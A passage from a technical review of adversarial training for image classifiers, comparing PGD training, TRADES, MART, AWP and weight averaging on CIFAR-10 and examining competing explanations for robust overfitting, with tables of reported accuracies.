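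Reweighting the training images carries a different risk. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes GAIRAT, which gives more weight in the loss to images that seem closer to the decision boundary. GAIRAT estimates closeness from how easily the training attack fools the network, so an image whose gradients are masked can seem far from the boundary. It would then get little weight, even though a better attack could easily fool the network on it.

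### What remains under strong attacks and equal tuning

Much of the difference between losses disappears in a controlled comparison. Using the same WideResNet-28-10, training procedure and strong attacks for each loss, Gowal and colleagues measured 51.93% robust accuracy for MART, almost the same as for TRADES and 1.1 points above PGD training. That gain is probably real, because it is well above the variation between repeated runs. With the extra images, TRADES still led PGD training by 1.04 points, but MART fell 0.16 points behind it.

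Without extra images, raising the perturbation budget of PGD training from the usual 8/255 to 9.6/255 brings it within 0.1 points of TRADES at 8/255. With the extra images, TRADES still leads by 0.7 points. When both methods use 8/255, the clean accuracy of TRADES is 2.1 to 2.6 points lower than that of PGD training. Without extra images, weight averaging improved PGD training more than replacing cross-entropy with TRADES or MART did.

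## Do newer methods beat early-stopped PGD adversarial training?

Some newer methods beat PGD adversarial training with early stopping, but by much less than they beat the original version. On CIFAR-10, TRADES leads by one to two percentage points under AutoAttack when both methods train a large network with the same settings. Adversarial weight perturbation, which attacks the network's weights as well as its inputs, adds 1.4 points to PGD training and 3.1 to TRADES. Routine settings can matter more than either method, and a poor choice of one setting lowers the score by almost six points.

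### The peak after the first learning-rate drop

Researchers often run ordinary training for as long as they can, because test accuracy tends to keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that doing the same in adversarial training does harm. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

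Robust accuracy under PGD-10 jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem. This robust overfitting appeared on every dataset tested. The final figure in the table is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Threat model | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points |
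|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

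The ImageNet rows are the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training two published networks instead of starting from scratch, and the results were noisy. For the ℓ∞ network, robust accuracy over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so the best checkpoint's result may be partly due to luck. The paper also gives the ℓ2 budget as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. The attack used seven steps of size 0.5, which makes sense only for a budget of 3.

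Larger networks also lose robust accuracy after peaking, but their peak is higher. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of the CIFAR-10 network, the best robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%.

The "best" checkpoints in the table were chosen for their accuracy on the test images, which a fair evaluation must not do. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images and used them to choose a ResNet-18 checkpoint. It scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best test checkpoint. An accuracy near 53% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to rank two good checkpoints but small enough to detect a decline of several points.

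### The comparison with TRADES

Rice and colleagues' best PGD-trained checkpoint reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. The TRADES result had seemed a large advance because it was over ten points above the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' wide network. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES with the longer training schedule, it peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%.

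The published TRADES result already depended on early stopping. Pang and colleagues point out that the TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. Mădry and colleagues had trained for 200 epochs without early stopping, so the original comparison was between TRADES with early stopping and a baseline without it.

Rice and colleagues' own version of the attack was slightly stronger, leaving 56.8% accuracy for PGD training and 55.0% for TRADES. Their introduction compares this 56.8% with the published 56.6% for TRADES, which was measured with the weaker attack. This comparison understates PGD training's lead, which is 1.8 points when both networks face the stronger attack and 1.1 points when both face the weaker one.

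They concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost all recent improvements to PGD training. Early stopping explains only part of the ten points, though. Even their final PGD checkpoint, at 48.6%, was more robust than the original PGD network, so other training settings must have helped.

### Other remedies for the decline

Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. ℓ1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights, and ℓ2 regularisation penalises their squared size. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last remedy adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which an ordinarily trained classifier labels.

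| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 51.4% | 47.0% | 84.6% |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 53.6% | 44.8% | 85.1% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.6% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 81.0% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 82.8% |

For early stopping, the "final" figure is for the checkpoint chosen on held-out images. (The paper gives the final figure for ℓ2 regularisation as 48.6% in another table, but its reported drop of 8.8 points fits 44.8%.)

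None of the remedies matched early stopping when training ran to the end. Weak versions did not prevent the decline, and strong versions held back learning so much that the network never became very robust. ℓ2 regularisation and mixup added at most 0.4 points when combined with early stopping, too little to count as an improvement.

Only the extra images made a clear difference. The 59.8% is probably somewhat too high, because robust accuracy fluctuated over a range of almost 10 points late in training and Rice and colleagues report its highest value on the test set. But the benefit is well supported, since Gowal and colleagues gained 7.6 points from the same number of extra images when testing with much stronger attacks. The extra images also double the computation per epoch.

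### PGD training and TRADES under AutoAttack

Rice and colleagues measured robustness with PGD, which overstates it more for some training losses than for others. The early AutoAttack leaderboard listed 53.42% robust accuracy for their PGD-trained network and 53.08% for TRADES. But the PGD-trained network was twice as wide, so those figures don't show which method is better either.

Pang and colleagues provide a better comparison because they trained both methods on the same networks with the same settings. The table includes two values of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. All the networks use early stopping.

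| Network | Weight decay | PGD training, PGD-10 | TRADES, PGD-10 | PGD training, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | 53.58% | 53.60% | 48.51% | 48.96% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0002 | 52.08% | 54.60% | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.0005 | 56.60% | 57.41% | 52.19% | 53.83% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0002 | 51.39% | 53.86% | 49.03% | 51.18% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 0.0005 | 57.57% | 57.40% | 53.26% | 54.22% |

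Under AutoAttack, TRADES leads in every row, by 0.45 to 2.22 points. With the higher weight decay, most of that lead disappears under PGD-10. On the largest network, PGD training is 0.17 points ahead under PGD-10 but 0.96 points behind under AutoAttack. The finding that early-stopped PGD training matches TRADES therefore depends partly on the attack used for testing.

Whether TRADES beats PGD training also depends on weight decay. Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training, and the TRADES paper used 0.0002. When Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with each paper's own settings, PGD training reached 52.19% under AutoAttack and TRADES reached 51.54%. With equal settings, TRADES scores higher. Its clean accuracy is 1.1 to 2.3 points lower than PGD training's in all five rows, so its modest gain in robustness comes with a similar loss in clean accuracy.

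### How much routine settings matter

Pang and colleagues checked the training settings of 21 published methods and found little consistency. Weight decay took three values between 0.0001 and 0.0005, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs. Readers could mistake the effect of any of these differences for an effect of the method.

Each row of the next table changes one thing about the same baseline, a PGD-trained WideResNet-34-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005 and 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack. Softplus is a smooth replacement for the usual activation function, which has a kink at zero.

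| Change | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | 46.43% | −5.76 |
| Adam instead of gradient descent with momentum | 46.52% | −5.67 |
| Weight decay of 0.0002 | 48.72% | −3.47 |
| Softplus activation | 52.70% | +0.51 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 53.00% | +0.81 |
| Twice the width | 53.26% | +1.07 |
| TRADES loss | 53.83% | +1.64 |

Lowering the weight decay to 0.0002, the value Mądry and colleagues used, reduces robustness by about twice as much as TRADES improves it. This mistake is easy to miss because clean accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.2% at all three weight decay values.

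Lower weight decay makes the network learn faster, but robust overfitting also starts sooner. To separate these effects, Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epoch 40, before overfitting began. The networks with lower weight decay reached the same clean accuracy as before but were still less robust, so weight decay affects more than when overfitting starts.

The learning rate also has to suit the batch size. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%. Multiplying the learning rate by four, in proportion to the batch size, raised it to 55.49%. In Rice and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-18, the best robust accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 54.0% depending only on the learning rates used before and after the first learning-rate drop.

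Small gains from separate settings do not simply add up. On WideResNet-34-10, Softplus and label smoothing of 0.1 gained 0.51 and 0.55 points separately but only 0.82 together. When Pang and colleagues also stopped the attack from updating the batch normalisation averages, almost all of the gain disappeared, leaving robust accuracy at 52.21%.

### Attacking the weights as well as the images

PGD training makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the image. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) proposes making it less sensitive to changes in the weights too. Its method, AWP, minimises the loss under the worst combination of two perturbations:

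$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + v,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here v is the change to the weights, and the limit applies to each layer l separately. With γ = 0.005, a common setting in the paper, a layer's weights can change by at most 0.5% of their norm. The limit is relative because the size of a layer's weights means little by itself. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged.

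One update of AWP with PGD training runs as follows:

1. Attack the batch with PGD-10, using the current weights θ.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights that raises the average loss on the attacked batch, which gives θ + v.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ + v, on the same attacked images.
4. Go back to θ and apply that gradient there, so that θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ + v), where η is the learning rate.

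Each image has its own perturbation δ, but the whole batch shares one v. AWP favours weights in a flat region of the loss. Suppose a network has a single weight, and two of its values give a loss of 0.2. Moving the weight a distance d from the first value adds 50d² to the loss, and moving it from the second adds 2d². A perturbation of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.70 at the first value but only to 0.22 at the second, so AWP favours the second.

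The extra gradient adds one forward and backward pass to the eleven that PGD-10 training already needs, an increase of about 9%, and measured training time rose by about 8%. Taking more gradient steps on the weights brought almost no further benefit. Random changes to the weights didn't help at any size. Small ones didn't change the loss surface, and large ones made the network hard to train.

The paper reports these results on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-34-10:

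| Method | Clean accuracy, without AWP | Clean accuracy, with AWP | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% |

With AWP, TRADES beats early-stopped PGD training by 3.6 points and loses only 0.7 points of clean accuracy. The standard deviations over five runs were below 0.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it comes from tuning, since Pang and colleagues' better-tuned TRADES networks averaged 53.94% without AWP, which would reduce the benefit of AWP from 3.1 points to 2.2. The gain is also smaller with extra unlabelled images. AWP raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with such images only from 59.53% to 60.05% under AutoAttack.

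The gains reported on other datasets should be read with similar caution. On SVHN, AWP raised a ResNet-18's best accuracy under PGD-20 from 53.36% to 59.12%. But Rice and colleagues had already reached 61.0% under PGD-10 with plain PGD training on the same kind of network. PGD-20's ten extra attack steps would seldom lower accuracy by the 7.6 points that separate the two baselines, so the one in the AWP paper was probably weak.

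AWP also removes most of the need for early stopping. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with AWP had 54.73% accuracy under PGD-20 after the last epoch, compared with 44.44% without it. Early stopping avoids the late decline in accuracy under attack but gives up any useful learning that would have followed, which may be why AWP can improve on it. According to the paper, an early-stopped network classifies only about 60% of its training images correctly under attack, roughly 20 points fewer than it would after 200 epochs.

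### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging is simpler than AWP. After each update, the training program adds a little of the latest weights θ to a running average:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta + 0.0005\,\theta$$

This average mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The attack and the updates still use θ.

In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, averaging raised a PGD-trained ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% and slowed training by 1%. Both figures come from the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, so averaging appears to add 6.2 points on top of early stopping, which would make it far more effective than TRADES or AWP. But Gowal and colleagues gained only 1.4 points from averaging on a larger network that also used early stopping.

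The difference more likely comes from the baseline. Pan and Yao's plain PGD network scores 48.35% under PGD-10, about 5 points below the early-stopped ResNet-18 networks of Rice and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, it scores 4.2 points below the 48.51% that Pang and colleagues measured.

Pang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with a label smoothing of 0.4, the amount Pan and Yao used, and it reached 48.83%. Pan and Yao's averaged network scores 1.7 points higher, close to the benefit Gowal and colleagues found. This is only a rough estimate because the code and schedules differ, but a gain of one to two points is more believable than six.

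### Does the learning-rate schedule explain the weak baseline?

Pan and Yao trained for 100 epochs with a schedule that raises the learning rate to a maximum and then lowers it smoothly almost to zero. Rice and colleagues had tried four gradual schedules, which lowered the rate in ten small steps, linearly, along a cosine curve, or in a cycle that first rises and then falls. In every case, the best checkpoint was less robust than with a sudden large drop. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also reports that cyclic schedules often work worse in adversarial training than stepwise ones.

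A smooth schedule doesn't prevent the decline in long runs either. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), networks trained for 200 epochs with a linear or cosine schedule still overfitted severely after epoch 130. Rice and colleagues found that single-step training with a 50-epoch cycle ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, about as good as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch stepwise run, but longer cycles led to robust overfitting.

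By contrast, *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) reported little overfitting in a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 100 epochs with a cyclic schedule, and the last checkpoint did best on held-out images for every method. But its attacks searched a learned set of image corruptions instead of the usual ℓ∞ perturbations, so the result may not carry over to those.

The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because Pan and Yao's averaged network used the same one and reached 55.05% under PGD-10. A more likely cause is the combination of a smooth schedule and no averaging. While the learning rate is high, the weights fluctuate, and this noise lowers the accuracy of any single checkpoint. A sudden drop in the learning rate removes the noise quickly, before overfitting has gone far. With a smooth schedule, the weights may settle only after overfitting has begun to lower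 accuracy. Averaging the weights cancels much of the noise at any stage, so a good checkpoint can come earlier.

The clean accuracies fit this explanation. Pan and Yao's plain network has 85.35%, compared with 82.36% for their averaged network and 82.52% for Pang and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18. High clean accuracy with low robust accuracy is typical of a network that has trained past its peak. Rerunning the plain PGD baseline in Pan and Yao's code with a sudden drop in the learning rate would test this directly.

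### What a fair comparison requires

For a fair comparison, a new method and its baseline should use the same network, data and perturbation budget, and each should have its weight decay, batch size and learning rate tuned on held-out images. Using the same tuning values for both is better than using whatever each paper chose, but it can still favour the method those values were first tuned for.

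Early stopping should use held-out images for both methods too. The AWP paper instead reports, for each attack, the checkpoint that did best on the test set under that attack. This raises every score slightly, and those of noisy training runs most. The baseline should also include weight averaging, since it adds almost no computation, and the final test should be AutoAttack or a stronger attack.

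Small differences in accuracy need repeated runs to confirm them. The choice of test images also adds some uncertainty, even with the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. If one network is right and the other wrong on 10% of the attacked images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The 0.45-point lead of TRADES on a ResNet-18 is therefore weak evidence by itself, while a 1.6-point lead on a larger network is much less likely to come from the choice of test images.

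Pan and Yao's benchmark meets most of these conditions, but it uses the same settings for every method instead of tuning each one. It also leaves out TRADES, MART and AWP, the methods with the strongest case for having beaten PGD training.

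## Why does robustness fall when training continues?

Robustness most likely falls because a lower learning rate lets the network memorise attacked training images that it could not learn to classify in a general way. Researchers disagree about why this memorisation reduces robustness, and have blamed labels that no longer fit the attacked images, images with very small losses, sharp regions of weight space, an imbalance between the network and the attack, and the loss of features that several classes share. These explanations overlap, and remedies based on different ones work about equally well.

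### What an explanation has to account for

The decline in robust accuracy follows the drop in the learning rate. In the experiments of *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, the decline began whenever the rate dropped, and a larger drop made it worse. Without a drop, robust accuracy stayed level until training ended. The decline also grew with the perturbation budget up to about 10/255, then shrank at larger budgets.

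Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy declined with continued training at every network width they tried. They also found double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Researchers often cite double descent to explain why very large networks do well in ordinary training. Extra width raised robust accuracy in adversarial training too, but extra epochs lowered it, even though longer training also lets a network fit more complicated functions and so might be expected to help. Model size alone therefore cannot explain the decline.

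Finally, ordinary training shows no comparable decline on the same images. An explanation therefore has to involve something that the attack adds.

### Labels that no longer fit

An attacked image keeps the label of the original, even if the perturbation has made the image more ambiguous. Dong, Liu and Shang argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) that this amounts to training on partly wrong labels. Suppose 100 similar images of deer are altered so that each should count as a deer with a probability of only 90%. Labelling all 100 as deer then mislabels about ten of them.

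For an attack that uses the true class probabilities, they prove that the share of wrong labels is at least about

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here q is the average probability of the assigned label on clean images, L limits how fast the class probabilities change, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of those probabilities. For small ε, the bound grows with ε and shrinks as clean images become less ambiguous. Dong and colleagues observed the same two effects on the decline in robustness. For example, the decline was smaller when they trained only on images that a group of models classified confidently.

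In the most informative experiment, researchers removed the attack from the training loop by perturbing 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then running ordinary training on the fixed result. The new network overfitted strongly when the adversarial perturbations had ε = 16/255, but not when they were replaced with Gaussian noise of size 80/255. Overfitting therefore doesn't require an attack that keeps adapting to the network, and large perturbations alone don't cause it.

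Label noise would also explain why clean accuracy holds up. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when networks memorised randomly assigned labels, their error under attack rose sharply while their clean error grew much more slowly.

To correct the labels, Dong and colleagues train a network adversarially and use its predictions as labels for a second network. They soften these predictions and mix them with the original labels, using held-out data to choose how much to soften and mix. On CIFAR-10, the chosen settings turn a prediction of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for an image of the first class into a label of about (0.62, 0.26, 0.12). Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.35% at the best checkpoint to 41.42% at the last without the correction, but only from 49.05% to 48.80% with it.

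The decline at larger budgets is harder to explain, because labels should match the attacked images even less well there. The network may no longer be able to fit such strongly attacked images, which would give it less opportunity to memorise their labels. But if so, the network's capacity to memorise matters as much as the noise.

Dong and colleagues also saw overfitting at a fixed learning rate, which conflicts with the finding that overfitting requires a drop in the rate. In their longest runs, a medium-width network's robust error rose and stayed high, while a wider network's error began to fall again after 1,000 epochs. A small network never overfitted. Both findings could hold if their fixed rate was already low, or if a high rate only delays memorisation.

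### Images with a small loss

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) attributes this decline, called robust overfitting, to attacked training images with small losses, which the network already fits well. The paper bases this on a comparison of training runs that leave out attacked images in different loss ranges. Its remedy, MLCAT, keeps every image but raises any loss below a set minimum. One version does this by perturbing the network's weights.

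MLCAT changes how closely the network fits its training data. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 trained with the weight-perturbing version gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 after 200 epochs. Only 20% of the training images had a loss below 0.5, or a probability above 0.61.

This explanation and the one based on label noise could both apply to the same images at different times. They seem to conflict because images with small losses look easy, but an ambiguous image also has a small loss once the network has memorised it. Leaving out an image when its loss becomes small also resembles early stopping applied to one image at a time, so it would limit memorisation regardless of why memorisation is harmful.

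### Sharp regions of weight space

A network is in a sharp region of weight space if small changes to its weights greatly increase the loss. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured this increase for both random and worst-case weight changes. Their networks moved into sharper regions as they overfitted, so early stopping in effect selected networks in flatter regions. Training methods that produced more robust networks also tended to leave them in flatter regions.

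AWP, the method that attacks the weights as well as the images, acts on sharpness directly. The loss it minimises, ρ at the perturbed weights w + v, has two parts:

$$\rho(w+v) = \rho(w) + \big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big]$$

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* treats the term in brackets as a measure of sharpness and argues that reducing it narrows the gap between training and test robustness.

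Sharpness describes the overfitted network well but doesn't explain why the network became sharp or why ordinary training avoids the problem. Sharpness may also be a consequence of memorisation. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that softening the labels also leads to a flatter region, even though this doesn't act directly on the weights.

Part of that flattening could come from lower confidence. Dividing all of a network's output scores by ten leaves its answers unchanged but makes its loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. The loss can therefore become flatter while the network gets the same number of attacked images right.

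### A network that overpowers the attack

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* treats adversarial training as a game between the network and the attack. At a high learning rate, the two stay balanced. A lower rate lets the network draw finer boundaries around individual images, so it can fit perturbed images it used to misclassify.

To check this, the researchers collected attacked images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and retested the network on them after epoch 150. The network classified most of them correctly when trained with a drop in the learning rate, but fewer than 25% without one.

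The proposed harm comes from non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose an attack adds a faint cat-like pattern to a photograph of a truck, so that the network classifies it as a cat. If the network then memorises the altered photograph as a truck, it learns to treat that pattern as evidence for trucks. An attacker can later use the same pattern to make the network classify a new photograph of a cat as a truck.

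This account predicts that if the network mistakes many attacked training trucks for cats before the drop, it will mistake more attacked test cats for trucks afterwards. The researchers found this reversed relation between pairs of classes. It strengthened after the drop and was almost absent without one. But the experiment supports label noise equally well as an explanation. An attacked truck that resembles a cat still carries the label "truck", which would produce the same pattern.

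The explanations differ over what should happen if the attack is strengthened after the drop. A larger budget should restore the balance of the game, but it should also make the labels less accurate. Raising ε from 8/255 to 10/255 or 12/255 after the drop reduced the decline in robustness, as the game account predicts, although raising it to 16/255 harmed robustness. A strict version of the game account has difficulty explaining overfitting on a fixed set of perturbed images, because the model has no active attack to overpower. The model could still memorise misleading patterns in those images, so this result is weaker evidence against that part of the explanation.

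### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of cross-class features, which several classes share. Wheels, for example, help the network distinguish cars and trucks from cats and birds, but wheels on a car also raise the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can lower it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

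To measure how much a network relies on shared features, they break each class's score into contributions from the features in the last layer. If g_j(x) is the strength of feature j in image x and W_ij is its weight for class i, its contribution is g_j(x)W_ij. They average these contributions over attacked test images of class i to obtain a vector A_i, then compare the classes:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i\rVert\,\lVert A_j\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},\,0)$$

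If wheels, a car roof and a truck bed contribute (2, 2, 0) for cars and (2, 0, 2) for trucks, the correlation C between the two classes is 0.5. If the contributions change to (0.5, 3, 0) and (0.5, 0, 3), C falls to 0.03. The class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the positive correlations over all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best checkpoint | CAS, last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
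|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At the usual budget, the average positive correlation per pair falls from 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. Wei and colleagues found a similar loss of shared features on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with ℓ2 attacks, and in a vision transformer. They found little change when the network learned from another network's softened predictions, and no notable change late in ordinary training.

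CAS is not a general measure of robustness. In every row, the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS but a higher robust accuracy than the network had at epoch 10. Wei and colleagues also use the table to argue that overfitting lessens at large budgets because a network that learned fewer shared features has fewer to lose. The drop in robust accuracy shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.2, but as a share of the best accuracy it barely changes (11%, 12% and 10%).

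They support the account with a model of three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Features have mean μ and standard deviation σ when present, and are zero otherwise. Above a certain ε, the weights that minimise the robust loss are zero for the shared features. They also prove that giving shared features more weight, up to the weight of the unshared ones, makes the correct class more likely to score higher than any given other class.

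But a correct answer requires beating both rivals at once. For μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.4, training drops the shared features, and this improves robust accuracy. Restoring them with equal weight raises the chance of beating a given rival from 58% to 61%, but lowers the chance of beating both from 58% to about 45%. The measurements on real networks therefore support the account better than the proof does, but they show only that the two declines occur together.

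### Clean accuracy alongside robust memorisation

Li and Li theorise that a network can generalise well on clean images while only memorising how to resist attacks on its training images. More and colleagues describe this line of work as analysing phase transitions in training and how complex a function the network must represent.

A simplified linear example shows how the two can coexist. Suppose that a useful feature adds 1 to the correct score of a new image, and that the network has also memorised the noise in one training image that lacks this feature. The noise consists of 10,000 values of ±0.1, and the network gives each a weight of 0.01 with the matching sign.

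| Image | Score before the attack | Score after an attack with ε = 0.03 on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training image | 10 | 7 |
| New image | About 1 | About −2 |

The noise in a new image is unrelated to the memorised noise, so it usually changes the score by only about 0.1, and the network still classifies the image correctly. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that matches the memorised weights and lowers the score by 3, which is enough to make the network misclassify the image.

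### Why robust teachers can fail their students

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) builds on this kind of analysis to study adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the predictions of an already robust teacher network on attacked images. A more robust teacher doesn't reliably produce a more robust student. Across a collection of public models, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

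Lee and Chung attribute the fall in robustness to training images that the student network cannot learn to classify robustly. To find these images, they trained 60 ResNet-18 networks and 60 of the much larger WideResNet-34-10, with six methods and ten random seeds per method, and used each network's best checkpoint. Under attack, all 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, compared with 1,559 for the WideResNet-34-10 networks.

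They then replaced up to 20% of the images in a learnable training set with these unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable images, both in PGD training and in training with a teacher that was confident about them. When the teacher was uncertain about them, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between sharpness and overfitting, because the researchers changed the proposed cause directly.

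Their proof uses a two-layer student that can detect one robust feature but not another. If every training image contains the detectable feature, the student's robust test error approaches zero. If a few images contain only the other feature, the student memorises their noise, and its robust error on new images rises to at least about 50%. A confident teacher leads to the same failure as ordinary hard labels, while an uncertain teacher prevents it for longer than memorisation normally takes.

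In the proof, the attack can change the noise at test time but not during training. This makes the failure easier to prove, because real adversarial training would penalise some of the weaknesses that memorised noise creates.

The practical test is to measure a teacher's entropy on unlearnable images. Entropy measures uncertainty and ranges from 0 to 2.30 for ten classes. Lee and Chung compared two teachers using five distillation methods, and the table shows the averages across those methods.

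| Teacher's entropy | Student's final accuracy under AutoAttack | Drop in robust test accuracy from its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The teachers also differed in other ways, and the second may have been less confident about all images. Softening the first teacher's predictions only on the unlearnable images would be a more direct test.

Unlearnable images also cannot determine the size of the decline by themselves. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, PGD training lost 6.1 points under AutoAttack on a WideResNet-34-10 and 5.2 on a ResNet-18, although the larger network has less than a third as many unlearnable images by Lee and Chung's count. The larger network may lose more because it memorises its unlearnable images more completely.

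### Does a successful remedy confirm its explanation?

In the explanations based on label noise, small losses and unlearnable images, the model fits particular images too closely. The drop in the learning rate allows this close fitting, which may in turn lead to sharpness and the loss of shared features. Lin attributes ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all to excessive memorisation of certain training patterns.

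Their remedies also give similar results. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* compares several of them on a ResNet-18, including its own method, ReBAT. Temporal ensembling trains the network partly on an average of its own earlier predictions.

| Method | Main target | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | None | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| Weight averaging | Sharpness | 49.89% | 43.83% |
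| Temporal ensembling | Memorised labels | 50.12% | 49.09% |
| AWP | Sharpness | 50.09% | 49.85% |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | Small losses | 50.70% | 50.32% |
| ReBAT | Imbalance with the attack | 51.13% | 51.22% |

Every remedy except weight averaging removes at least four-fifths of the decline. Most also act on more than one proposed cause. This version of MLCAT perturbs the weights, as AWP does. ReBAT uses a smaller drop in the learning rate and keeps the network's predictions close to those of its averaged copy, which softens the labels and flattens the loss.

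If two remedies worked on separate causes, combining them should help more than either alone. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* reports that adding temporal ensembling to MLCAT did not improve robust accuracy, which suggests that both limit the same memorisation. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* interprets nearly all the rival remedies as ways to weaken the network or strengthen the attack, but an explanation that can fit every successful remedy gains little support from any one of them. The experiments with fixed perturbed images, stronger attacks after the drop and substituted unlearnable images are more informative because their results could have contradicted the explanations.

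## Does robustness come from learning different features?

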